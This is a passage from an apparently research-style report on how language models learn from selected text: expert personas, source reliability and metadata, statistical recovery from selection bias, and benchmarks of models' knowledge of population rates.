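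Zhou and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on trivia questions with 50 such phrases added. Its accuracy averaged 40% with expressions of certainty and 47% with expressions of uncertainty. On one set of questions, it scored 63% with no added phrase, 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's", so the hedge also lowered accuracy, but by less. "Online says it's" raised the score to 66%, so some claims in the text can help.

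The Stack Exchange counts may not explain these scores. Each prompt already marked where the answer began, so the model had little need to infer whether the text was a question or an answer. Much of the drop in accuracy also came from verbs that presuppose the truth of what follows. With "We realize it's", GPT-3 named only 14% of capital cities correctly, while many other phrases led to perfect scores.

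### Expert personas on factual questions

An expert persona is an instruction to play a specialist, such as "You are a lawyer". Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many subjects. The study's later revision used nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. No role did significantly better than no role at all, and some did worse. Roles that matched the question's subject did slightly better than other roles.

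Accuracy rose substantially when Zheng and colleagues picked the best role for each question after seeing the results. But with 162 roles tried on each question, at least one will often be right by luck. Methods for choosing a role in advance often did no better than choosing at random.

According to Kassis (2026) in *Scientific Agents*, a December 2025 Wharton report by Basil and colleagues, *Playing Pretend*, similarly found no consistent benefit from expert personas. This held across six models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

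Kassis then tested a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 4,488 questions from nine science benchmarks, using profiles of about 2,500 words that describe how a particular kind of scientist works. The model scored 0.6 percentage points lower with a profile matching the question's field than with the baseline prompt, "You are a helpful assistant" (95% interval −1.5 to +0.2). It scored about the same as the baseline when given only the profile's opening sentence, and a profile from an unrelated field raised its score by 0.3 points compared with the matching one. Kassis works for the company that publishes the profiles, so he seems unlikely to be biased towards finding no benefit.

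*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports a larger loss. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a very short persona and to 66.3% with a long one. The paper suggests that a persona shifts a model toward following instructions at the expense of recalling facts.

Hu and colleagues did find that personas helped models trained on the written reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek's R1. These models did better on reasoning, coding and science questions with any persona, whether or not it matched the subject. If the persona had worked by selecting expert sources, the matching one should have helped most. The researchers think the models were responding to the extra text.

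### Better answers, or answers that sound more expert?

Personas look more useful when the questions are open-ended and another model grades the answers. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 such questions. With a carefully chosen expert role, its average score for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92 out of 5, but clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55 and accuracy from 4.05 to about 4.0. The role slightly raised the overall score on requests for advice but lowered it on requests for an explanation.

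Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest recent evidence of a benefit in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They collected real requests in which users had given the model a role, and made a copy of each without the role. The table shows how adding the role changed the scores of five of the eight models, in percentage points.

| Model | Depth of expertise | Correctness, as judged by a model | Following explicit instructions |
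|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +9.1 | −28.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +1.6 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +4.5 | −20.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +0.5 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.6 | −17.0 |

The gain in depth persisted after Ji and colleagues adjusted for answer length, and human raters largely agreed with the model's judgments of depth. In one case, adding "as a data scientist" to a request about predicting sepsis changed the content of the answer, which included more specific methods and a warning about giving fluids to patients with brain injuries. The apparent gain in correctness is less certain, because it became a loss with some other judges. The evidence that the answers followed instructions less well is firm, because a program checked requirements such as answering in exactly eight sentences.

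People can easily mistake a change in style for a gain in accuracy because detail makes an answer look expert. Suppose that a tenth of a model's claims are wrong with or without a persona, and that the errors are independent. An answer with 4 claims has a 34% chance of containing an error, while one with 10 claims has a 65% chance. The longer answer looks more knowledgeable but is also more likely to mislead someone. Similarly, Ji and colleagues found that personas tended to increase unsupported details such as statistics and citations, but the increase disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length.

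### Why base models and chat models may differ

Nearly all of these persona experiments used post-trained models. For a base model, which has only been pretrained, "written by a leading expert" is evidence about what document it is continuing. A chat model may treat the same words as a request to write like an expert. Its developers have also trained it to give good answers by default, so asking for an expert may add little. So the failure of personas to improve chat models doesn't show that a claim of expertise has no effect on a base model.

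In the trivia experiments, Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy was higher with phrases expressing doubt than with emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain". The difference was 7.6 points in the base version of GPT-3, 5.3 points in a version trained to follow instructions, and 2.9 points in GPT-4. But GPT-4 also answered more questions correctly, so the gap may have narrowed for reasons other than post-training. Among the models that Hu and colleagues tested, those most heavily trained to follow system prompts lost the most accuracy on MMLU when given a persona. A clearer test would give the same questions and claims to one model before and after post-training.

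### Can models learn which sources are reliable?

Even if authors' claims about themselves are poor evidence, a model could learn other signs of reliability. Two studies from 2023 support this, though they used models that are now far out of date.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that truthful sources share features such as a formal style, so a model can recognize them as a group. They trained Alpaca, an early chat model, on true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Its share of truthful answers to other questions, with no factual overlap, rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers instead lowered the share to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia didn't raise it above 39%.

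Alpaca may partly have learned the shortcut of answering "no", which is often right for such questions. On a second set of misconceptions, its score rose only from 54% to 59%, which could be chance. Joshi and colleagues also trained small models on arithmetic by invented authors, some of whom usually gave wrong answers. When the authors who were right about one operation were also right about the others, it was easier to detect from a model's internal activity whether it would answer truthfully. A general sign of truthfulness is therefore more useful if the same sources are reliable on many subjects.

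*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether a model can learn to trust a source from its track record. The model was trained on statements about the meanings of made-up names, each labeled with one of two random strings. Statements with the first string agreed with other training text, while those with the second contradicted it. The model then learned more from new statements labeled with the first string than from those labeled with the second. Because the strings were random, this difference must have come from how well their earlier statements matched the other text. The effect was small, and in one test the model learned even better from statements with a string it had never seen.

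More recent studies show that models treat named sources differently. When two sources conflicted, 11 of the 13 models in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media users. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that such preferences were weaker in smaller models and depended on the context. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that models that process both images and text gave news brands different levels of credibility, and that these levels correlated with a fact-checking site's ratings. The comparison covered only eight outlets, and the site's ratings are disputed. A model could also have learned a newspaper's reputation from what people say about it, without learning how often the newspaper is right.

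Knowing that a source is unreliable is different from using that knowledge properly. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits the Learn2Discern benchmark with separating the two. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave models four-choice questions along with a prediction of the answer. If the predictor is right 25% of the time, its choice carries no information, and if it is never right, its choice should be ruled out. Yet Gemma and Qwen models moved towards the predicted answer in both cases.

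Models can also rely too heavily on a prompt's statement about how reliable a source is. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Gemma deferred to wrong answers in 1.3% of cases when the prompt described the source as right 20% of the time, and in 58.6% when it said 90%. GPT-5.4 changed much less. Greater deference would be reasonable if the description were true, but it was only a sentence in the prompt. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) also found that models give weight to advice labeled as coming from experts. The researchers had randomized whether the advice was right, so the result shows the influence of the label rather than a learned judgment of reliability.

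### Claims in the text and information from outside it

A web address recorded by the program that collected a page is better evidence of the page's source than a name in its text, because anyone can write "New York Times" at the top of a page but few people can publish on the newspaper's website. Suppose that 20% of documents are reliable, and that 40% of reliable documents and 2% of unreliable ones come from one edited encyclopedia. Learning that a document has the encyclopedia's address then raises the probability that it is reliable from 20% to 83%.

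Language models usually train on text without such labels. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain before its text for the first 90% of training. Adding a suitable domain to test questions then raised the model's average score by 0.5 points, compared with 0.1 for a model trained without domains. On a common-sense test, the model trained with domains scored 54.7% with no domain in the prompt, 60.9% with that of a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

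This may not mean the model had learned which sites are accurate. Many of the addresses Gao and colleagues used in the first comparison, such as "factquizmaster.com", were invented. An invented site has no record of accuracy, so the model was probably responding to the words in its name, perhaps because they suggested quiz questions would follow.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared training on documents labelled with their web addresses to training on documents labelled directly for quality, with a score from 0 to 5 for educational value. Training with full addresses raised the average test score from 46.7% to 47.8%, and adding a suitable address to the questions raised it to 48.3%. Even the direct quality label gave little benefit. The model trained with it got 46.6%, or 47.0% when the prompt included the top quality score. Fan and colleagues also failed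 to reproduce the improvement from Gao and colleagues' training method, though they used different data and tests.

A web address in a prompt is just text that the user typed, so it can work as outside information only if the model has learned from training that such labels are genuine. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep the labels in training data as accurate as possible. They think users could still put a false address in a prompt, as long as such prompts never become training data.

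## Can true rates be recovered from a selected record?

Two hypothetical worlds have a million people each. In world 1, 10% of people have had a certain illness, and writers record 9% of those people and 1% of everyone else. In world 2, 50% of people have had the illness, and writers record 1.8% of those who have had it and 1.8% of those who haven't.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who have had the illness | 100,000 | 500,000 |
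| Number of them in the record | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| People who have not had it | 900,000 | 500,000 |
| Number of them in the record | 9,000 | 9,000 |

Each world ends up with a record of 18,000 people, half of whom have had the illness, so nobody could tell from the record which world it came from. More text wouldn't help, because if writers in both worlds covered ten times as many people in each group, half of the 180,000 people in each record would still have had the illness. But asking 100 people chosen at random from the population would almost certainly show which world it was, since about 10 would report the illness in world 1 and about 50 in world 2.

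### When the record is enough

Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, worked out when researchers can recover a population rate from selected data. They start from a causal diagram that includes the causes of selection. A rate is recoverable if any two populations that fit the diagram and produce the same selected data must have the same rate.

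Their main theorem is about P(y | x), the chance of outcome y among people with feature x. Without outside data, P(y | x) can be recovered exactly when the outcome is independent of selection given x. In other words, among people with the same x, those with the outcome must be just as likely to enter the record as those without it.

This diagram meets the condition, with wealth as x and scandal as y:

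S ← wealth → scandal

Here newspapers choose whom to cover by wealth alone. They might cover half of the rich and 1% of everyone else, but a rich person in a scandal is as likely to be covered as any other rich person. The scandal rate among the rich people they cover is therefore the true rate for the rich, and the same goes for everyone else.

This diagram fails the condition:

wealth → scandal → S

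Now scandals attract coverage, so they are overrepresented in the record among both rich and non-rich people. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a pair of worlds much like the two above to prove that the true rates cannot be recovered from the selected data. The outcome affects selection in only one world, and the true rates differ, but the selected data are identical.

A diagram can fail even if the outcome has no effect on selection:

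S ← famous family → wealth ← risk-taking → scandal

Suppose that people get rich through a famous family or by taking risks, that newspapers write more about famous families, and that risk-taking leads to scandals. Among the rich, those from famous families are less likely to be risk-takers, because their families already explain their wealth. The rich people who appear in newspapers will therefore have fewer scandals than the rich in general. McMilin's diagram for dates and gender also fails the condition. McMilin suggests census and labor statistics as possible sources of outside data.

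Stronger assumptions can sometimes make up for missing data. Bareinboim and colleagues mention a method by the economist James Heckman that assumes linear relationships and normally distributed variation. Suppose, for example, that heights follow a bell curve and a record lists everyone taller than 180 cm. The shape of the recorded part then determines the rest of the curve, but the record can't show that the missing part has that shape. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) finds that selection bias in a model of women's employment cannot be removed without assumptions of this kind.

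### What survives when only the outcome affects selection

In an earlier example, 20% of the rich and 10% of everyone else were in scandals, and being in a scandal made anyone four times as likely to be covered. The table shows this example for 10,000 people, 10% of them rich, if newspapers cover 40% of people in scandals and 10% of people who aren't.

| | In a scandal, world | Not in a scandal, world | In a scandal, record | Not in a scandal, record |
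|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 200 | 800 | 80 | 80 |
| Not rich | 900 | 8,100 | 360 | 810 |

As before, the scandal rates are too high in the record, but the odds ratio is unchanged. P(x | y), the chance of the feature given the outcome, is also unchanged. In both the world and the record, 18% of people in scandals and 9% of people not in scandals are rich.

In case-control studies, medical researchers recruit people with a disease and people without it and compare their pasts. A study of 500 lung cancer patients and 500 other people can't show how common lung cancer is, because the researchers chose those numbers. It can still estimate the odds ratio between smoking and lung cancer, as long as smoking didn't affect who was recruited within either group. *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) deals with the odds ratio in more complicated causal diagrams.

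A single outside number, the outcome's base rate, then restores P(y | x). Suppose a survey finds that 11% of the whole population is in a scandal, which is odds of 11 to 89. The odds in the record are 440 to 890, four times as high. Selection must therefore have multiplied the odds of scandal by 4, and dividing by 4 undoes it:

- For the rich, the recorded odds of 80 to 80 become 1 to 4, or 20%.
- For everyone else, the recorded odds of 360 to 810 become 1 to 9, or 10%.

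This correction goes badly wrong if wealth also affects coverage. In the report's first example, where either wealth or scandal was enough to attract writers, the true scandal rate was 10% for rich and non-rich people alike. Applying the same method to that record, with the correct base rate of 10%, gives a scandal rate of 1.8% for the rich and 38% for everyone else. It also implies that 78% of the population is rich. Someone who knew that only 10% were rich would realize the assumption about coverage was wrong, but would not know the true scandal rates.

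Outside data about some other variable can help too. Bareinboim and colleagues show that P(y | x) is recoverable if the outcome is independent of selection given x and a further variable c, and if outside data show how common each value of c is among people with each x. The formula takes the rates from the record and the weights from outside:

P(y | x) = sum over c of P(y | x, c, S = 1) × P(c | x)

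*Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (He, Wang and Li, 2025) applies the same idea to experiments. In its simulation, half of all patients are severely ill, but a trial recruits 70% of the severe cases and only 30% of the mild ones. If the drug cures 40% of severe cases and 80% of mild ones, the trial's cure rate would be 52%, because most of its patients are severely ill. Weighting the two groups equally gives the true rate of 60%. Randomly assigning patients to treatments would not have fixed this, because assignment happens after they enter the trial.

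### How much can a record show without these assumptions?

Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, asks what range of answers the data allow if nobody assumes anything about the missing cases. The true rate is

(share recorded × rate among the recorded) + (share unrecorded × rate among the unrecorded)

Suppose that a record covers 1% of a population, and that 60% of the people in it have the outcome. Those people make up 0.6% of the population. The rate among the other 99% could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the true rate is between 0.6% and 99.6%. The width of this range always equals the share of people left out, so doubling the record's coverage to 2% would narrow it by only one percentage point. Calculating the range also requires knowing the size of the population, which has to come from outside the record.

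To narrow the range, someone has to assume something about how people enter the record. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, limits k, the factor by which having the outcome multiplies a person's odds of being recorded. If t is the share of people recorded, g is the rate among them, and the record always reports the outcome correctly, his formula becomes

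true rate = g × [1 + (k − 1) × t × (1 − g)] / [k × (1 − g) + g]

The table applies it to the example above.

| Assumption about the odds of being recorded | Possible true rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6% to 99.6% |
| At least as high for people with the outcome | 0.6% to 60% |
| 1 to 10 times as high for people with the outcome | 14% to 60% |
| 2 to 10 times as high for people with the outcome | 14% to 43% |
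| Within a factor of 2 in either direction | 43% to 75% |
| The same for everyone | 60% |

Knowing only the direction of selection narrows the range by about 40 percentage points. Raising the lower limit well above 0.6% requires assuming a maximum strength for the selection, which is usually harder to justify than its direction.

Stronger assumptions give narrower but less believable answers, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". The usual assumption is that missing cases are like recorded ones that share certain known features. This gives a single answer, but the data can never refute the assumption.

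Another kind of assumption lets us use information from a place with better records. Suppose one region has records on 90% of its people, 12% of whom have the outcome. The true rate there must be between 10.8% and 20.8%. If the outcome is equally common in all regions, this range applies everywhere. The data can sometimes refute an assumption like this, because two regions whose ranges don't overlap can't have the same rate.

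Manski and Molinari (2020) used such bounds in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. By April 6, 2020, about 0.5% of people in Illinois, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy had taken a test. With no assumptions about untested people, the possible infection rates spanned more than 98 percentage points in each place. Manski and Molinari then assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, and that 10% to 40% of negative results were wrong. This lowered the upper limits to 52% in Illinois, 65% in New York and 51% in Italy.

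Stoye objects to Manski and Molinari's assumption that up to 40% of negative results could be wrong, because the upper limit on the infection rate could then never fall below 40%, even if every test came back negative. He instead assumes that tests detect 70% to 95% of infections, a range that medical research supported. If 10% of tests are positive, Manski and Molinari's assumptions allow an infection rate of up to 46%, while Stoye's allow at most 14%. Both assume the same direction of selection, so the difference comes entirely from how they describe test errors.

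### Why a huge record can be worth less than a small survey

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of an average taken from any sample, random or not:

error = ρ × √[(1 − f) / f] × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population, and ρ is the correlation across the whole population between having the outcome and being recorded. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation.

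In world 1, ρ is 0.18, f is 1.8% and σ is 0.3, so the error is 0.18 × 7.4 × 0.3 = 0.40, which is the gap between the recorded rate of 50% and the true rate of 10%. The typical error from asking one random person would be σ, or 0.3, so by this measure the record of 18,000 people is less accurate than a random sample of one.

Much smaller correlations also do great damage. For a large population, the size of a random sample that would be equally accurate is about

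[f / (1 − f)] / ρ²

Meng used a large online survey to estimate that the correlation (ρ) between responding to a poll and supporting Donald Trump in the 2016 US election was about −0.005. With that correlation, combined polls of 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. A difference in response rates that hardly anyone would notice could produce this correlation, with about 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of other voters responding.

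A random sample of 400 has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. An analyst who treated the 2.3 million responses as random would report a margin of less than 0.1 points, and the resulting interval would almost certainly miss the true figure. In Meng's words, "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) explains that the usual error bars are too narrow because they include only sampling error.

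Meng could estimate ρ because the election revealed the true result. Usually ρ can't be calculated from the record itself, because the record contains only people who were recorded. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem in evaluations of AI systems, where complaints and flags often determine which conversations human graders see. One of its tests sampled user-rejected responses at about twice the rate of others. With 5% of responses graded, ρ was only 0.029 in size. By Meng's formula, such a sample is worth at most about 63 random responses, however many responses that 5% contains.

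Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found an even greater loss in India. A weekly survey of about 25,000 Facebook users overestimated the share of adults with a first COVID-19 vaccination by 37 percentage points on average. In a typical week it was about as accurate as a random sample of two people. A weekly telephone survey of about 2,700 people was off by 14 points.

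The large surveys did better at measuring changes over time and, in the United States, differences between women and men. If selection distorts the two figures being compared by a similar amount, much of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The errors don't cancel this way in collider bias, where selection distorts the groups differently.

A large selected dataset can be more accurate than a small survey. Meng compares administrative records covering 80% of a population with a survey of 1% of the population that has a 60% response rate. The records are more accurate unless their data defect correlation is more than about 26 times that of the survey. This advantage comes from covering most of the population, which written records of people's lives rarely do.

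### Statistics inside the text

The two worlds above are indistinguishable because their records contain only individual cases. Real text also contains census tables, surveys and death statistics, which count people whom nobody wrote about individually. A sentence reporting that 10% of the population has had the illness would identify world 1. The theorem still holds, because it treats such information as outside data, even though a model receives the sentence in the same files as everything else.

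Text can also include information about what it leaves out. Someone with the record from world 1 could work out the true rate if they learned that people who have had the illness are nine times as likely to be recorded as people who haven't. The odds in the record are 1 to 1, so the odds in the world are 1 to 9, a rate of 10%. Studies that compare news coverage with causes of death provide this kind of information, as do estimates of how many side effects go unreported.

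A reader has to treat the results of a random survey differently from ordinary recorded cases. Suppose world 1's record also includes a report on a random survey of 1,000 people, 100 of whom had had the illness. Pooling them with the 18,000 recorded cases gives a rate of 48%, while the survey alone gives 10%, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Meng recommends giving small, high-quality sources far more weight than their size suggests.

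*Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that language models fail to allow for how their training text was sampled. For example, people who know the answer to a question may post it online, while people who don't know usually post nothing, so the text contains too few examples of "I don't know". But a model could also learn from surveys how many people don't know something.

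Published statistics also have gaps. Governments count births and deaths more carefully than scandals, and a figure may cover the wrong year or country, or use a different definition. Journalists also choose which figures to repeat. If 20 small surveys produce estimates scattered around a true rate of 10% and newspapers report only the highest, readers will see a number that is too high, even though every survey used a random sample.

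Associations are harder to recover than single rates. If a census shows that 10% of people are rich and a survey shows that 10% are in scandals, the share of rich people in scandals could be anything from 0% to 100%. To find the true association, a reader needs either a table that counts people by both features or an estimate of the selection odds ratio, which depends on all four coverage rates.

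## How well do current models know population rates?

Text about individual people is heavily selected, but a model could still learn population rates from the censuses and surveys in its training data. Several research groups have tested whether models know these rates by comparing their answers with official statistics and large surveys.

### A benchmark of American statistics

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, built a benchmark of 169 tasks from ten US datasets on subjects such as income, health, drug use, household finances, political views, occupations and arrests. In 75 tasks, the model has to show how an outcome varies with one feature, such as marijuana use by age. In the other 94, it has to show how a yes-or-no outcome varies with two to five features together, such as diabetes by age, sex and income.

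A typical question was "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?", with lettered answers for yes and no. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each letter. If it gave 1% to the letter for yes and 3% to the letter for no, they counted this as a rate of 25%. They also averaged over different orders of the answers, because models can favor an answer based on its position in the list.

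A model scored 100 if its rates were statistically indistinguishable from the data, and 0 if they were no closer than a trivial guess. For yes-or-no outcomes, the trivial guess was either 50% for every group or the more common answer for everyone (0% or 100%), whichever was closer to the truth. Suppose 30% of a group have used a drug and the model estimates 45%. Its error of 15 points is a quarter smaller than the 20-point error from guessing 50%, so it scores 25. Small errors lower the score more when the outcome is rare. If the true rate is 2%, an estimate of 5% scores zero because the trivial guess of 0% is closer.

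The main test used open-weight models, including Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Phi-4. The best average score was 22 on tasks with one feature and 17 on tasks with more than one.

Models did best on arrests, occupations, college degrees and census data. Government websites publish the exact tables used for arrests, occupations and degrees, so the models may have seen the answers in training. Tables that combine several features are harder to find. When the researchers let GPT-4.1 search the web for 11 tasks that needed such tables and on which it had scored zero, it scored zero on all of them again.

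Models do not necessarily remember published tables. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) describes asking three models for the published results of the 2022 General Social Survey, one of the ten datasets in the benchmark. All three answered every time that they did not recall the figures, though a model's answer about its own memory is weak evidence.

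### Asking about a person, or asking for a share

"Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" is an odd way to ask for a rate. The literal answer is yes, because some 16-year-olds have, but the best guess about one unknown teenager is no if fewer than half have. A model that knew every rate exactly but put all its probability on the likelier answer would score zero on any task where the same answer was likelier in every group.

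Plečko and colleagues repeated the 94 harder tasks using questions like "What is the probability that a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?", with ranges such as 5% to 10% as the answer choices. Phi-4's average score rose from 17 to 33, Gemma 3 27B's from 13 to 33, and Llama 3 70B's from 7 to 27. The smaller Llama 3 8B did worse. For the three that improved, the original question format had failed to measure much of their knowledge.

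GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, tested on 63 of these tasks with the new wording, did better than the open-weight models. But no model beat a baseline that gave every group the true average for the whole population. That baseline scored 46 on the 94 tasks. Plečko and colleagues say this confirms that current models do not know real-world distributions.

The baseline is harder to beat than it seems because it starts with the true average. Suppose the rate is 20% in one group and 30% in another of the same size. The baseline predicts 25% for both and is off by 5 points on average. A model that predicts 30% and 40% gets the difference between the groups exactly right but is off by 10 points on each rate. So a model can do worse than the baseline and still be fairly accurate about how groups differ.

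*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), by Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, compared the two kinds of question using 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew survey of Americans. In one test, models answered as individual participants in an interview, and the researchers added up the answers. In the other, models estimated what share of people would choose each option. The table shows the average error, measured as the percentage of answers that would have to move to another option to match the survey. Assigning equal shares to all options would give an error of 27.1%.

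| Model | Stating shares, base | Stating shares, post-trained | Answering as individuals, base | Answering as individuals, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 23.6% | 21.3% | 26.3% | 45.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 27.8% | 28.5% | 24.8% | 37.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 22.3% | 18.5% | 27.4% | 42.7% |

Post-training made the three models much worse at answering as a varied group of people, because their answers became too alike. It slightly improved two of them at stating population shares. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only on stating shares, had the lowest error, 14.2%.

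The same method's accuracy can also vary widely between questions. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) treats one model's answer probabilities as population shares. The error was 2.0 percentage points for medical debt, 13.3 for having a retirement account, and 23.5 for a question about parenting.

### Rates that nobody has published

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can estimate statistics rather than recall them. It uses 178 statistics, most of which had probably never been published, calculated from Glassdoor data on jobs, PitchBook data on company funding, and NHANES, a US health survey that includes physical examinations. Most of the statistics describe groups defined by one to three randomly chosen conditions. One example is the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have high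 cholesterol.

Models gave a probability distribution for each statistic, and the researchers compared the average of each distribution with an estimate from a few randomly chosen records. The table shows how often o4-mini's average was closer to the truth than the estimate from the records.

| Data | Against 5 records | Against 10 | Against 20 | Against 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glassdoor (jobs) | 37% | 22% | 13% | 9% |
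| PitchBook (company funding) | 51% | 51% | 49% | 51% |
| NHANES (health) | 74% | 60% | 47% | 38% |

Renda and colleagues conclude that the models' estimates were about as useful as five records, which can still help someone who has hardly any data. Combining o4-mini's estimate with five records gave a better answer than the records alone in about 70% of cases. The other models included GPT-4o, o3-mini and Qwen3-235B. All of them tended to overestimate, and their confidence was often a poor guide to their accuracy.

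*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 400 similar questions. Larger models were generally more accurate. At the highest reasoning effort, the median error was 21% of the true value for Gemini 3 Pro and 23% for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 91% for Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. In a small trial, web search made Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 less accurate.

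The models also gave ranges that were supposed to contain the true value 95% of the time, but the ranges contained it between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and reasoning effort. Some of this overconfidence may come from the wording, since an example question asks for a "95% confidence interval", which in a survey report usually describes only sampling error. That error is small in a large survey. Hobor and colleagues could correct most of the problem by widening each model's ranges according to its errors on questions with known answers.

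On questions about percentages, the models beat a fixed guess of 50% in 89% of cases for personality traits, 70% for health statistics by country, 66% for jobs, and 61% for NHANES. They did better on widely discussed subjects than on specialized health data. For NHANES, their median guess was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%.

In OpenEstimate, o4-mini did best on NHANES, which seems to contradict this. But OpenEstimate compared the model with estimates from a few random records rather than a fixed guess of 50%, and its NHANES questions included averages, such as weight and cholesterol, as well as percentages.

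### National averages and differences between groups

Newer models seem to know national averages fairly well. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash what share of people in 40 countries would choose each answer to ten World Values Survey questions. The models' estimates were generally close to each country's most recent survey results, though several years behind, and rarely reproduced reversals in a country's values.

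Differences within a population are harder for models to know. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) used the same survey to compare up to 687 groups, each defined by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. It tested GPT-5.6 Terra, the older Mixtral, and several open-weight models with 2 to 31 billion parameters, some of them further trained on German or Mexican survey answers.

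The models had a median accuracy of 0.83 out of 1, but a baseline that ignored the groups and always gave the average survey answer did at least as well in 157 of 164 tests. Da Silva and colleagues also measured structure, meaning whether groups that gave similar answers in the survey were also similar in the model's answers. The median structure score was 0.06, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

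Most of the models made groups too similar, but larger differences between groups did not usually help. In nine tests of models without extra training, the groups differed more than in the survey, but the correlation behind the structure score exceeded 0.1 in only one of those tests. Extra training on survey answers from Germany or Mexico didn't improve overall fidelity on average either.

These models had to answer as members of each group, the task that post-training made harder in the Pew experiment. They might have done better if asked what share of each group would choose each answer. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. A model trained only on published statistics could predict in which direction European groups differ from their national average. On surveys like those in its training data, it did as well as Claude Opus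 5 and 5.5. The author's company sells a product based on the model.

### Do the estimates add up?

Researchers can also look for errors without knowing the true rates, by checking whether a model's answers agree with each other. If women and men each make up half of a population, and 10% of the women and 20% of the men have an illness, the overall rate has to be 15%. This is the law of total probability:

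P(X) = sum over z of P(z) × P(X | z)

*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, a 2026 study, reports that the latest models often break this law when they estimate population rates. When the models answered as different kinds of people, adding up their estimates for small subgroups often gave a result closer to human data than asking about the whole population did. The models therefore had some information about the subgroups that their overall estimates did not reflect.

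The strongest models do much better when the evidence is in the prompt. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gave seven models short sets of records, such as a news source's past accuracy, and asked for each part of the formula separately. The two sides of the formula differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the gap was equivalent to about 9 points for a probability near 50%. GPT-6.1 Sol can still be inconsistent about rates it has to estimate from memory, since this test supplies the information.

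In *Same Place, Different Answer*, Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026) asked language models to estimate the populations of census tracts in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, and separately those of the smaller block groups that make up each tract. The sum of a model's block group estimates differed from its estimate for the whole tract by a median of 12.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 12.6% for Grok 4.7. Random variation between runs would have produced a gap of only about 5% or 6%.

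Such gaps appear if a model pulls each estimate towards a typical size. Suppose a typical block group has 1,200 people, a typical tract has 4,000, and a model moves every estimate halfway towards the typical size for that kind of area.

| | True population | Estimate for the tract | Estimate for each block group | Sum of the block groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tract with 2 block groups of 2,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
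| Tract with 6 block groups of 700 | 4,200 | 4,100 | 950 | 5,700 |

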